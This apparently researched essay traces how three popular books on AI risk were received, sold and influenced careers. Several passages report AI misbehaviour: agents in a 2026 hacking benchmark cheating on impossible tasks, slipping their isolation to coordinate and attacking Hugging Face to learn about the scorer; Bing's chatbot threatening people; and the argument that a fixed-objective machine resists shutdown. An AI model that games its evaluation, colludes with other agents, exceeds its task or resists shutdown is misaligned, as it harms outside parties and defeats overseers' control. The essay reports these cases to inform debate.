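# Human Compatible, The Alignment Problem and The Precipice: how three popular books on AI risk were received and what they changed

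## What are the three books, and how many people did they reach?

*Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* and *The Alignment Problem* are books about the dangers of advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence. They were written by a computer scientist, a philosopher and a science writer for people outside the field, and came out between October 2019 and October 2020. All three writers worry about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Engineers might build one before anybody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Alignment is the central technical problem in AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of control over it.

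In 2019 that field was small, and its best-known popular book was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the field's money and many of its workers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The movement gives away large numbers of books, which makes it harder to count readers.

### The arguments

*Human Compatible* is by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Viking published it in the United States on 8 October 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell directs, wrote in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) that he explains in the book why he now considers his own discipline a threat to the human species.

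Russell criticises what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so the machine will sacrifice whatever the objective omits, and a more capable machine can sacrifice more. Russell imagines a system told to reverse ocean acidification, which succeeds through a chemical reaction that uses up the oxygen people breathe. In a milder case that already exists, social media companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and one way to get more clicks is to change users so that they are easier to predict. Russell adds that people with extreme political views click more predictably. A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

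In place of the standard model Russell offers three principles. They are guidance for developers, and he does not mean anyone to write them into the machine as rules:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle is the most important, and Russell shows why with a small calculation. A robot is considering a hotel booking for its owner, Harriet. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the booking and leave Harriet free to switch it off. There is a 40% chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she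 lets it go ahead, which is worth +30 on average. Proposing the booking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, so the robot does best by letting Harriet decide. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the better of E[U] and 0. The whole advantage comes from uncertainty, because a robot that already knows the sign of U gains nothing by deferring. It also depends on Harriet knowing what is good for her, and real people often don't know what is good for them.

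Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote *The Precipice* about existential risk, the chance of an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Bloomsbury published it in Britain on 5 March 2020 and Hachette in the United States on 24 March. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic between those dates. According to the reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Ord's thesis is that humanity has a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years and should make reducing that chance a major global priority. Ord dates the dangerous period, the "Precipice" of the title, from the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, since humanity will either learn to control its destructive power or fall victim to it.

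Ord puts unaligned AI highest among the risks that make up the 1 in 6, at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics follow at 1 in 30, with nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. These are his best guesses rather than the results of a formula. AI accounts for roughly three fifths of the total risk on these numbers, but takes up a much smaller share of the book. It shares a chapter on future risks with engineered pandemics, and the rest of the book deals with asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear near misses and the moral case for protecting future generations. Many people who bought *The Precipice* in the spring of 2020 may have wanted to read about pandemics.

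Brian Christian came to the subject as a writer, with two earlier books about computing and human life, *The Most Human Human* and *Algorithms to Live By*. W. W. Norton published *The Alignment Problem* on 6 October 2020. It is a work of reporting based on interviews with researchers, and readers need no technical background.

The first of its three parts, "Prophecy", is about systems that predict. Christian describes COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and how ProPublica journalists found that its errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants. COMPAS cannot observe crimes, so it has to learn from arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where the police look. In another case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals gave these patients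 more intensive care. A hospital that sent them home based on the model's prediction could have killed them.

The second part, "Agency", covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and its links to research on dopamine and curiosity. The third part, "Normativity", features Ord and covers machines that learn from people, either by imitating them or by inferring their goals from their behaviour. Russell also explores the second method, called inverse reinforcement learning, as a basis for learning human preferences.

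Christian uses this order to make his argument. He treats a biased risk score and a runaway superintelligence as the same mistake at different scales, though they look like separate subjects and have separate experts who have not always got on. In both cases, somebody trains a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system gets very good at the stand-in. A reader who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist can still accept most of *The Alignment Problem*, whereas *Human Compatible* is harder to accept in part.

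### Sales and ratings

There is no public sales total for any of the three books. Such totals usually come from BookScan, a service of the data company Circana that adds up sales at the outlets that report to it. The press reports BookScan totals mainly when they are very high, as in Publishers Weekly's *First Week Sales of Onyx Storm Top One Million* (2025), about a fantasy novel. Christian's publisher calls him a "best-selling author", a label he had already earned with his earlier books.

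Later editions are indirect evidence that publishers still saw a market, though they don't show how many copies were sold. CHAI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian versions of Russell's book. CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) dates a British reissue with a new afterword to 28 September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Hachette Book Group's page for *The Precipice* lists an American paperback from March 2021, and there is also a Czech translation.

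The nearest thing to a common measure is Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books. The totals below are sums of the star counts on the Goodreads pages for *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *Nad propastí. Existenční riziko a budoucnost lidstva*, the Czech edition of Ord's book. The Czech page carries mostly English reviews, so its total almost certainly covers every edition.

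| Book | Publisher and date | Ratings | Written reviews | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Viking, October 2019 | 5,121 | 605 | July 2026 |
| *The Precipice* | Bloomsbury, March 2020 | 5,103 | 636 | March 2026 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Norton, October 2020 | 5,353 | 618 | August 2026 |

The three rating totals are within 5% of each other and were counted up to five months apart, so they cannot be used to rank the books. Assuming most people who rate a book have read at least some of it, the totals suggest that each book has had at least about five thousand readers.

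Estimating readership from Goodreads ratings is guesswork. Most readers never rate anything, and nobody knows what fraction of these books' readers do. People who borrowed the book from a library or listened to the audiobook can rate it without having bought a copy, while people who bought it but never opened it usually don't rate it. Goodreads has also gained users over the years, so a book that gets ratings at a steady pace may be losing readers, and comparisons between books of different dates favour the more recent one. The raters aren't a cross-section of the public either. For example, one review of *The Precipice* is by Stefan Schubert, who has written widely on effective altruism, and is dated 17 February 2020, more than two weeks before the book went on sale. Each book could have tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of readers, and no published figure shows which.

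### Free copies

Figures are available for one channel that distributed *The Precipice*, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism and advises people on careers that tackle large global problems. Its page on the book offers a free copy by post to anyone who joins its newsletter, and describes Ord as a trustee of the organisation.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours counted 45,026 books given away in 2022, 45,459 in 2023 and 32,312 in 2024, or about 122,800 in total. These figures cover all titles, with no breakdown by title. *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2023) puts the cost for 2022 at $1.04 million, or about $23 a book. Subscribers that year could choose between *The Precipice*, William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and the organisation's own career guide. Bella, the head of marketing,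 said in the comments that the career guide made up more than half the orders, so *The Precipice* and *Doing Good Better* together accounted for at most about 22,500 copies in 2022. If the career guide kept its majority through 2024, all the other titles together accounted for at most about 61,000 copies over the three years. 80,000 Hours has since added a fourth book.

The giveaway may have put tens of thousands of copies of *The Precipice* into circulation, but it is much less clear how many new readers the book gained. Some recipients were already close to the movement. For example, 80,000 Hours asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to pass the offer on to friends, ideally aged 18 to 25 and interested in doing good with their careers. People like that might have bought or borrowed the book anyway. Others presumably ordered it only because it was free. The organisation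 tries to refuse orders that arrive through "freebie" websites, and a commenter on the forum appeal expected a burst of cancellations from people who had signed up only for the book.

However, Bella and 80000_Hours reported 167,000 new newsletter subscribers in 2022, up from 30,000 the year before. Sponsorship of YouTube channels was the largest single source of that growth, so many of the subscribers must have been new to the ideas. When the organisation surveyed recipients of its free books, 89% said they had read some of the book and 38% said they had read all of it. Bella told readers to adjust both figures down, since people tend to overstate their reading and the sample was not representative. The second problem is selection bias, because people who never opened the parcel are less likely to answer a survey about it. The survey also pools all the titles, so it gives no completion rate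 for Ord's book.

Free distribution can quickly match years of sales. Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, an early influence on effective altruism, sold about 45,000 copies in its first ten years. The charity of the same name then released a free anniversary edition and distributed about as many copies in six months. That doesn't mean Singer's readership doubled in that time, and the same caution applies to Ord's *The Precipice*.

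### Two later books, and what a bestseller list measures

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, had a far more organised launch. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future* (2022), MacAskill asked supporters to pre-order the book because the New York Times counts pre-orders as first-week sales. It entered the newspaper's hardcover non-fiction list at number 7, with a dagger, which marks titles for which some shops report bulk orders. A member of the launch team said that event organisers and university reading groups had placed large orders, partly so that the publisher would print enough copies, and that these made up "a minority of sales". The team member did not answer in the thread when asked whether that meant nearly half or closer to 1%.

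The blog Astral Codex Ten later put the book's worldwide sales at 100,000 copies. This was a blogger's passing remark, not a publisher's count, but it gives a rough sense of scale. For comparison, Publishers Weekly reported that Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory* sold nearly 95,000 copies in a single week of early 2025 at BookScan outlets alone.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and is entirely about extinction through superintelligence. Its supporters also worked hard to get it onto the bestseller lists, and it reached number 8 on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction list and number 7 on the combined print and e-book list.

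A place on the list shows that a book outsold most of its competitors for a week, and bookshops notice, so it can lead to more sales. But the newspaper prints ranks without copy counts, and a rank depends on what else came out that week. Pre-orders concentrate months of demand in a few days, which favours authors with an organised following. The list also misses slow sellers. A book that sold 300 copies a week for six years would reach more than 90,000, close to the figure for *What We Owe the Future*, but would have no chance of making the list.

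## What did reviewers praise and dispute?

Most reviewers liked all three books. Ian Sample of the Guardian called *Human Compatible* the most important book on AI of 2019, and Richard Waters of the Financial Times praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". *The Precipice* came out as Covid-19 was spreading, and the New Yorker's reviewer said it seemed "made for the present moment". Tom Chivers, in the Spectator, admired how Ord answers counterarguments in advance. David Shaywitz of the Wall Street Journal found *The Alignment Problem* nuanced and captivating, and Ezra Klein, in the New York Times, called it the best book he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI.

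Russell's book was longlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey business book award in August 2019, two months before it went on sale. Christian received more honours. His website lists him as a finalist for the Los Angeles Times science and technology prize, and in 2022 he won a science communication award from the US National Academies. In January 2024, Stephen Marche put *The Alignment Problem* first in a New York Times list of the five best books about AI.

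Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also admired Christian's book. In November 2021 he named *The Alignment Problem* among five books that had inspired him that year. His admiration didn't prevent Microsoft from releasing a chatbot with its Bing search engine in early 2023 that threatened revenge on a journalist for a negative story and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord, who recalled these threats in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, thinks Microsoft was hurrying to take search traffic from Google.

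### Would superintelligence arrive, and would it have common sense?

The harshest criticism of Russell came from two academics in October 2019, the month his book came out. One was David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, who reviewed it for Nature. He objected that Russell's definition reduced intelligence to skill at reaching goals, and he struggled to see any intelligence in the book's imagined machine that suffocates humanity while repairing the oceans. He also doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever appear, and thought the people building AI were the ones who needed controlling.

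Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, made a fuller argument in the New York Times. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) described human intelligence as a tightly integrated system. It includes emotions, desires and a sense of self, which nobody can easily remove, and even "irrational" biases may help people think flexibly. A machine that became generally intelligent might therefore lose a computer's speed and precision. Mitchell borrowed a question here from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered, "perhaps not". She also expected the machine's objectives to develop through contact with human society, so that common sense and social judgement would restrain it. Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove this. She put general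 machine intelligence "many decades, if not centuries" away.

Russell had replies to both points. He devoted a chapter to the sceptics and adapted it for the magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which argued for taking the danger seriously now. He had once guessed, at a private meeting, that superintelligence would arrive within his children's lifetime, but his case doesn't depend on that date. Nobody knows how long alignment will take either, so people who wait until superintelligence is close may run out of time. As for common sense, a machine can understand what people want and still have no reason to want it. If its objective omits something people care about, it can predict their distress in detail and give it no weight.

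Mitchell's estimate of the timing now looks badly wrong. In 2019 she could fairly write that machines were far below human level outside narrow domains such as chess and Go. But on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun.

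It hasn't on this evidence alone. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, and few other kinds of work offer such clear feedback. But the result counts against Mitchell's idea that a machine would lose its speed and precision if it could think flexibly. Williams thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

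An incident in July 2026 tested the claim about common sense more directly. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, through a benchmark of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. It also described one agent that refused because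 it judged the activity malicious.

These agents had plenty of social skill. They divided up the work, warned newcomers away from information that might disqualify them, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group. That skill did not restrain most of them, which is closer to what Russell predicted than to what Mitchell expected. Ord had made a similar point in his 2024 talk, saying that language models learn about right and wrong from an enormous amount of human writing, so the remaining challenge is to make them care about it.

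Mitchell could answer that the agents were not generally intelligent in her sense. However, if general intelligence includes good values by definition, no badly behaved machine could be evidence against her view, and such a machine would be just as dangerous whatever we called it. Leslie's worry about the builders has held up better. OpenAI wanted to keep some agents apart but gave them a shared software repository, which they used to talk to each other.

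### Too hard, too easy, or about the wrong danger?

In The Times, James McConnachie called *Human Compatible* fascinating and significant, but "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", because the technical parts were too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. The Kirkus reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks, also expected some readers to struggle, though Russell puts the most technical material in appendices. Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher who studies how people imagine AI, disagreed. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for Physics Today, Dihal (2020) rated Russell's explanations among the clearest available and thought readers without a degree in AI could follow them.

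McConnachie's philosophical complaint was that Russell avoids the subject of consciousness. Russell writes that nobody knows anything about it and that no behaviour requires it, but McConnachie suspected that a machine with purposes of its own might need it. Russell also expects people to need to become "good at being human" once machines do most of the work, and Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed the book for the Church Times, found little in it about what that would involve. This is a fair criticism of the ending, but Russell seems right to leave consciousness out of the question of danger, because Hugging Face had an attack to deal with whether or not the agents had any inner experience.

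Dihal's main objection was that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice. She thought catastrophic warming or a world war was a greater risk within the next generation, and that only a few brilliant people should study superintelligence. She did praise Russell's treatment of current ethical problems. John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth and reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, was content with the book's balance and called it a "well-argued middle ground".

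Readers who already knew the field asked instead whether Russell's plan would work. The blogger Peter McCluskey thought Russell had more relevant prestige than any earlier author on the subject, and was fairly convinced by his argument that machines built on his principles would be relatively safe. But McCluskey gave the principles only a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution. One difficulty is that a machine told to satisfy human preferences has to know what a human is and what a preference is, and in 2020 engineers mostly gave machines objectives through examples or easily measured rewards. McCluskey also doubted that developers would spend much extra time building Russell's kind of system if they could get a less safe one working sooner.

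Only the first of these difficulties has shrunk since then. It shrank because language models pick up concepts like "preference" from text before anyone trains them towards a goal. *The View from Here*, an August 2026 article in Air Mail, describes Russell's proposal as a relatively straightforward change of approach and says that "No one much listened."

### Ord's probabilities

Reviewers of *The Precipice* disputed how Ord measured the dangers more than whether they were real. Seth Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies many of the same threats. Baum (2022), in *Book Review*, thought the book stood out from others on the subject for its depth, scholarship and readability. He objected to Ord's emphasis on only the most extreme catastrophes, confidence in civilisation's resilience and use of quantitative risk analysis. He also wanted much more on solutions.

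Baum's first two objections are connected, because Ord counts a disaster as existential only if the loss is permanent. A war that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that destroys modern civilisation, and that survivors fail to recover in one case out of 50. The existential risk is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, the same as Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If they fail in one case out of five, the risk is 1 in 100. These inputs are invented to illustrate how much the estimate can depend on a judgement about recovery, for which history offers little evidence. Under Ord's definition, a likely disaster that kills billions can still pose only a small existential risk.

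Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, disputed the largest estimates, those for AI and engineered pandemics, which together supply about 13 of the roughly 17 percentage points in Ord's total of 1 in 6. Fodor argued that the exact figures matter, even if a much smaller risk would also deserve more attention than it gets, because Ord's central claim that the present is uniquely and unsustainably dangerous depends on high estimates.

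The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was friendlier but raised a deeper problem. There is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Depending on how much scepticism such scarce evidence warrants, a reasonable estimate for the century might be 1 in 1,000, less than a hundredth of Ord's figure.

Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds the worry that people could anchor on them too strongly. On the blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey expected many readers to have trouble with Ord's reasoning about events that have never happened. Such anchoring seems likely for a popular book, because readers who can't follow the reasoning can still remember "one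 in six".

Ord returned to the estimates in his 2024 talk and judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the originals heavily, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much.

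Ord's reassuring reasons for calling the AI picture "mixed" have dated quickly. He noted that language models, unlike the game-playing systems of 2019, were not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. He also thought their abilities might level off near those of the people whose writing they learned from. He hedged both points, and he expected people to succeed in building agents out of language models. By late 2026 they had, on a scale large enough for hundreds of agents to attack a company together, and a model had helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The dangers he named, including a race between the largest technology companies, are harder to discount. Anyone who accepts the reasoning in the talk should probably now put the AI risk higher than Ord did in 2024.

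### Can ethics wait?

The philosophical reviewer's longest criticism was of Ord's suggestion that humanity should first reach safety and then settle its moral disagreements during a "Long Reflection". The reviewer objected that some of those disagreements affect which risks to reduce first.

The procreation asymmetry is the philosophical view that creating a miserable person is bad, while creating a happy person is not a good that can make up for it. On some versions of this view, a future with trillions of people contains a great deal that is bad and nothing to offset it, so a peaceful extinction might be better than survival. But a permanent dystopia is terrible on almost any moral view. People who accept the asymmetry should therefore worry more about dystopia than extinction, and the reviewer thought the risk of dystopia was proportionately higher for AI than for other threats.

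Ord answers that survival keeps options open. Our descendants could still end humanity if they became convinced that they should, but extinction can't be reversed. The reviewer pointed out that survival can close options too, since humanity might lock itself into a dreadful future that it couldn't cut short, even by extinction. Survival might still be better on balance, but only by a narrow margin. Even so, the reviewer called the book the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on these questions.

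Bryan Appleyard, in the Sunday Times, thought Ord's analysis of the science exemplary and much of the writing thrilling, but he doubted that the book could "redirect humanity away from its self-destructive ways". Ord's own account of the pandemic gives this doubt some support, since a book alone was unlikely to prompt government spending that millions of deaths had not. Experts had expected governments to panic, overspend on preparing for the next outbreak and then lose interest. In Ord's view, even the panic never came, and British and American spending was disappointing.

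### Why did Christian get an easier ride?

None of the best-known reviews of *The Alignment Problem* resembles Leslie's or Mitchell's attack on Russell. An obvious explanation is that Christian gives so much space to existing harms. A third of his book covers predictive systems, with unfair risk scores among the main cases, so it addresses the algorithmic injustice that a critic like Dihal wanted to read more about.

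The closest thing to a comparison comes from Nature, which reviewed both *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*. In May 2021 Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, reviewed *The Alignment Problem* alongside Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a book about the labour, natural resources and political power behind the technology. Her review of Christian's book was favourable, and his website quotes the phrase "Meticulously researched and superbly written" from the journal. Dignum and Leslie both came to AI from the side of ethics and social responsibility, yet they reached very different verdicts. But they wrote 19 months apart, and Dignum might have liked Russell's book more than Leslie did.

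The endorsements on Christian's website show that he won over prominent people who often disagree about which dangers matter. Russell called the book fascinating. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, called it captivating. Cathy O'Neil, whose *Weapons of Math Destruction* is about harm from algorithms already in use, praised its survey of the "AI fairness" community. Authors don't print unfavorable comments, so the list can't show how typical these opinions were.

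Reviewers who praised The Alignment Problem did not always praise the same argument. O'Neil wrote about fairness, while Shaywitz emphasised the trouble algorithms cause when people apply them to real problems. A reviewer could admire the book on both subjects and remain unconvinced about superintelligence. Because Christian also covered present harms, reviewers may have left his long-term argument unchallenged without being persuaded by it.

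Christian's prose must also have helped. He was an experienced popular writer, and the National Academies gave him a prize for communication. Even specialists had trouble finding things he had missed. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, kept noticing apparent omissions, then found that Christian addressed them a few pages later. Another reader had prepared notes on the apparently missing case in favour of the COMPAS risk score before reaching the pages where Christian makes it.

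Christian's thesis is also milder than Russell's. Russell tells an entire discipline to rebuild its foundations, while Christian mostly reports on researchers who are already trying to fix things. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, excerpted by Book Marks, found it refreshing that Christian thinks "our ultimate conclusions need not be grim". The effect of the milder thesis is hard to separate from that of covering present harms, because both make the book easier for sceptics to accept.

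Timing explains less. Shaywitz praised Christian's book in October 2020, only a year after Leslie and Mitchell criticised Russell and two years before ChatGPT was released. Timing may have helped Christian to the top of Marche's list, which appeared 14 months after that release, when far more people wanted a book about AI.

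## Did the books bring researchers into AI safety?

Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he described what the book had and had not changed in his thinking.

The book made him more aware that losing control of superhuman machines could threaten humanity's existence. He followed Russell's arguments intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was good for science and society on balance, with some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

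Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. GPT-4 reasoned even better, apparently without any new design principle. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He has since become a prominent voice in AI policy.

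Bengio's response looks like a failure for Human Compatible. He read the book closely, understood the argument and kept doing the same work. His main reason for not worrying was that the danger seemed distant, and Russell had answered that objection in the book. Bengio started to worry because of a chatbot rather than Russell's answer.

But the book may also have prepared him. He already knew the argument about losing control of very capable machines, but he had no reason to expect them soon until ChatGPT came out. A researcher who had never thought about loss of control might have seen a machine that was starting to reason as only good news, especially if he had spent years trying to build one.

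Preparation seems the more plausible reading, though Bengio doesn't say that he thought back to Russell in 2023. Even if he did, the book could have made little difference, perhaps saving him a few months, because he would have met the same arguments when he started reading about safety that spring.

### What other readers report

Ada, a data scientist who helps organise effective altruism in Finland, also took the subject more seriously after reading Russell but did not change her work. Her essay *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) begins with the years she spent avoiding the question. At university she had learned to see AI as programming and statistics, and people who feared it seemed to her not to understand that. In 2021 she read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its passages about aliens in other universes made her take the risk less seriously.

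She liked *Human Compatible* far more. The technical parts seemed credible, and she decided that AI safety was "not some random nonsense", though still far from any method she knew. She then took a course in AI safety and finished it without a settled opinion. A friend who researches algorithms read both books on her recommendation. He thought Russell was "clearly not a madman", but found the whole subject too weird and stayed out of it.

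Ada also asked friends who were already worried about AI what they had read before they became convinced. The most common answer was that they had always found the subject important and had started reading for that reason. If interest often comes first, counting readers among AI safety researchers is a poor way to measure a book's influence. If 60 of 100 new researchers have read *Human Compatible*, but so have 60 of 100 equally interested people who chose other careers, there is no sign that the book made any difference. Asking only the people who joined produces selection bias, which can make almost any well-known book in the field seem to have drawn people into it.

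But books do sometimes change careers. Ada found three people on her course who had worked in machine learning before AI safety, and all three said *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off, had deeply influenced them. *How to become an AI safety researcher* collects interviews with eleven people in or near the field. One of them, Alex Turner, read *Superintelligence* in 2017 during a PhD in artificial intelligence, became convinced that safety was a big problem, and changed both his research topic and his supervisor. Three of the eleven described *Superintelligence* as particularly influential on their decision, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours.

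According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers also credit older online writing, namely Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction, with shaping their decision to join the field. Most of the eleven interviewees had entered the field before October 2019, so the books by Russell, Ord and Christian could not have brought them in. Their accounts show that a book can draw someone into the field, and Bengio remains the clearest case of a well-known researcher describing the effect of one of these three.

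By 2022 people in the field were at least recommending two of the books. That summer the host of a podcast on alignment research asked people which resources they would suggest to a friend new to the subject. Respondents paid to do technical alignment research gave *The Alignment Problem* 3.2 out of 4, behind only an introductory course and Rob Miles's YouTube videos. Those trying to enter the field gave *The Alignment Problem* and *Human Compatible* 2.8 each. The host did not ask about *The Precipice*.

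The same respondents rated how useful each resource had been to them. The host multiplied the average rating by the number of people who had spent more than half an hour with the resource. *Superintelligence* scored 166, while *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* each scored 85 at most. Some of that gap must come from Bostrom's five-year head start. The ratings also can't show whether a book made people interested in AI safety, because the respondents were already interested. One reader in an online thread about introductory material said *Human Compatible* had been their first book on AI safety and the right choice. Another complained that Christian had spent far more time on racist AI than on AI that might kill everyone.

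### How effective altruists found the movement

Larger numbers come from a regular survey of effective altruists, which includes a question about how respondents first heard of the movement. In 2024, 12.7% chose a book, article or blog post. The most common answers were personal contacts (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours (15.8%).

Of the 111 people who specified a book, 29.7% named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and 20.7% named Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. The lowest-ranked title on the list of most-named books was Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with 4.5%, or five people. *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *The Precipice* are not on the list, so each probably had about five mentions or fewer. Some respondents named an author instead of a title, but Russell, Christian and Ord are not among the five most-mentioned authors either, and the fifth author on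 that list had 2.6%.

This is a weak result for *The Precipice* in particular, because its author helped found the movement. But the question could hardly detect readers who got the book free from 80,000 Hours. They had to find that organisation before they could order a copy, so their first contact was 80,000 Hours or something earlier, even if Ord's book won them over.

The trend across years also offers little evidence that the books drew people in. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism from a book, article or blog post was about 11% in 2019, 9% in 2020 (Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein, *EA Survey 2020*) and 13.1% in 2022 (Sleegers and Moss, *EA Survey 2022*), a rise of only about two percentage points since 2019. Singer's books were by far the most cited in 2022, followed by *Doing Good Better*, so older titles still accounted for most of the first contacts made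 through books.

People credit books more often with helping them get involved in the movement than with introducing them to it. In 2024, 36.1% of highly engaged respondents said a book was important in getting them involved, compared with 18.3% of less engaged ones. These figures cover all books together, and highly engaged people may simply have read more. They were also more likely to credit most other influences, including personal contacts (60.9% against 26.5%) and local groups (40.5% against 19%). In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which asked a broader question, 21.5% of respondents put books about effective altruism among the largest influences on their ability to do good, compared with 38.7% for personal contacts.

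Discussing the 2022 results, a member of the survey team pointed out that many more effective altruists had read a book about the movement than had attended a local group. Yet respondents called groups important considerably more often. If reading and attending were equally effective, more respondents should have called books important than groups. This doesn't prove that groups work better, because committed people may be more likely to attend them, but it makes it hard to argue that books are an especially powerful influence.

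None of this measures entry into AI safety. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many AI researchers have no connection with the movement. If someone discovered effective altruism through Singer in 2015, read *The Precipice* in 2020 and then moved into AI safety, their answer to the first-contact question would still be Singer. An engineer who read *Human Compatible* and took a safety job without joining the movement would probably not answer the survey. The survey also misses people who joined and later left, so it would undercount the people a book first attracted if many of them soon lost interest.

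### Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, surveyed a more relevant group. Between September and November 2020 it invited people whose careers its staff and advisers considered especially promising, and 217 took part. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future and includes much of AI safety. They described what had led them to their current work or interests and which influences had most increased the good they expected to do.

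Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, divided the credit in two ways. The first covered 34 listed organisations, groups and bodies of writing. The second used only the few largest influences on each respondent, but also included conversations with particular people.

| Influence | Share among the listed items | Rough share with personal contacts included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
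| Books, blog posts and other content | 20–30% | 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | 10% |
| Particular people | not included | 30% |

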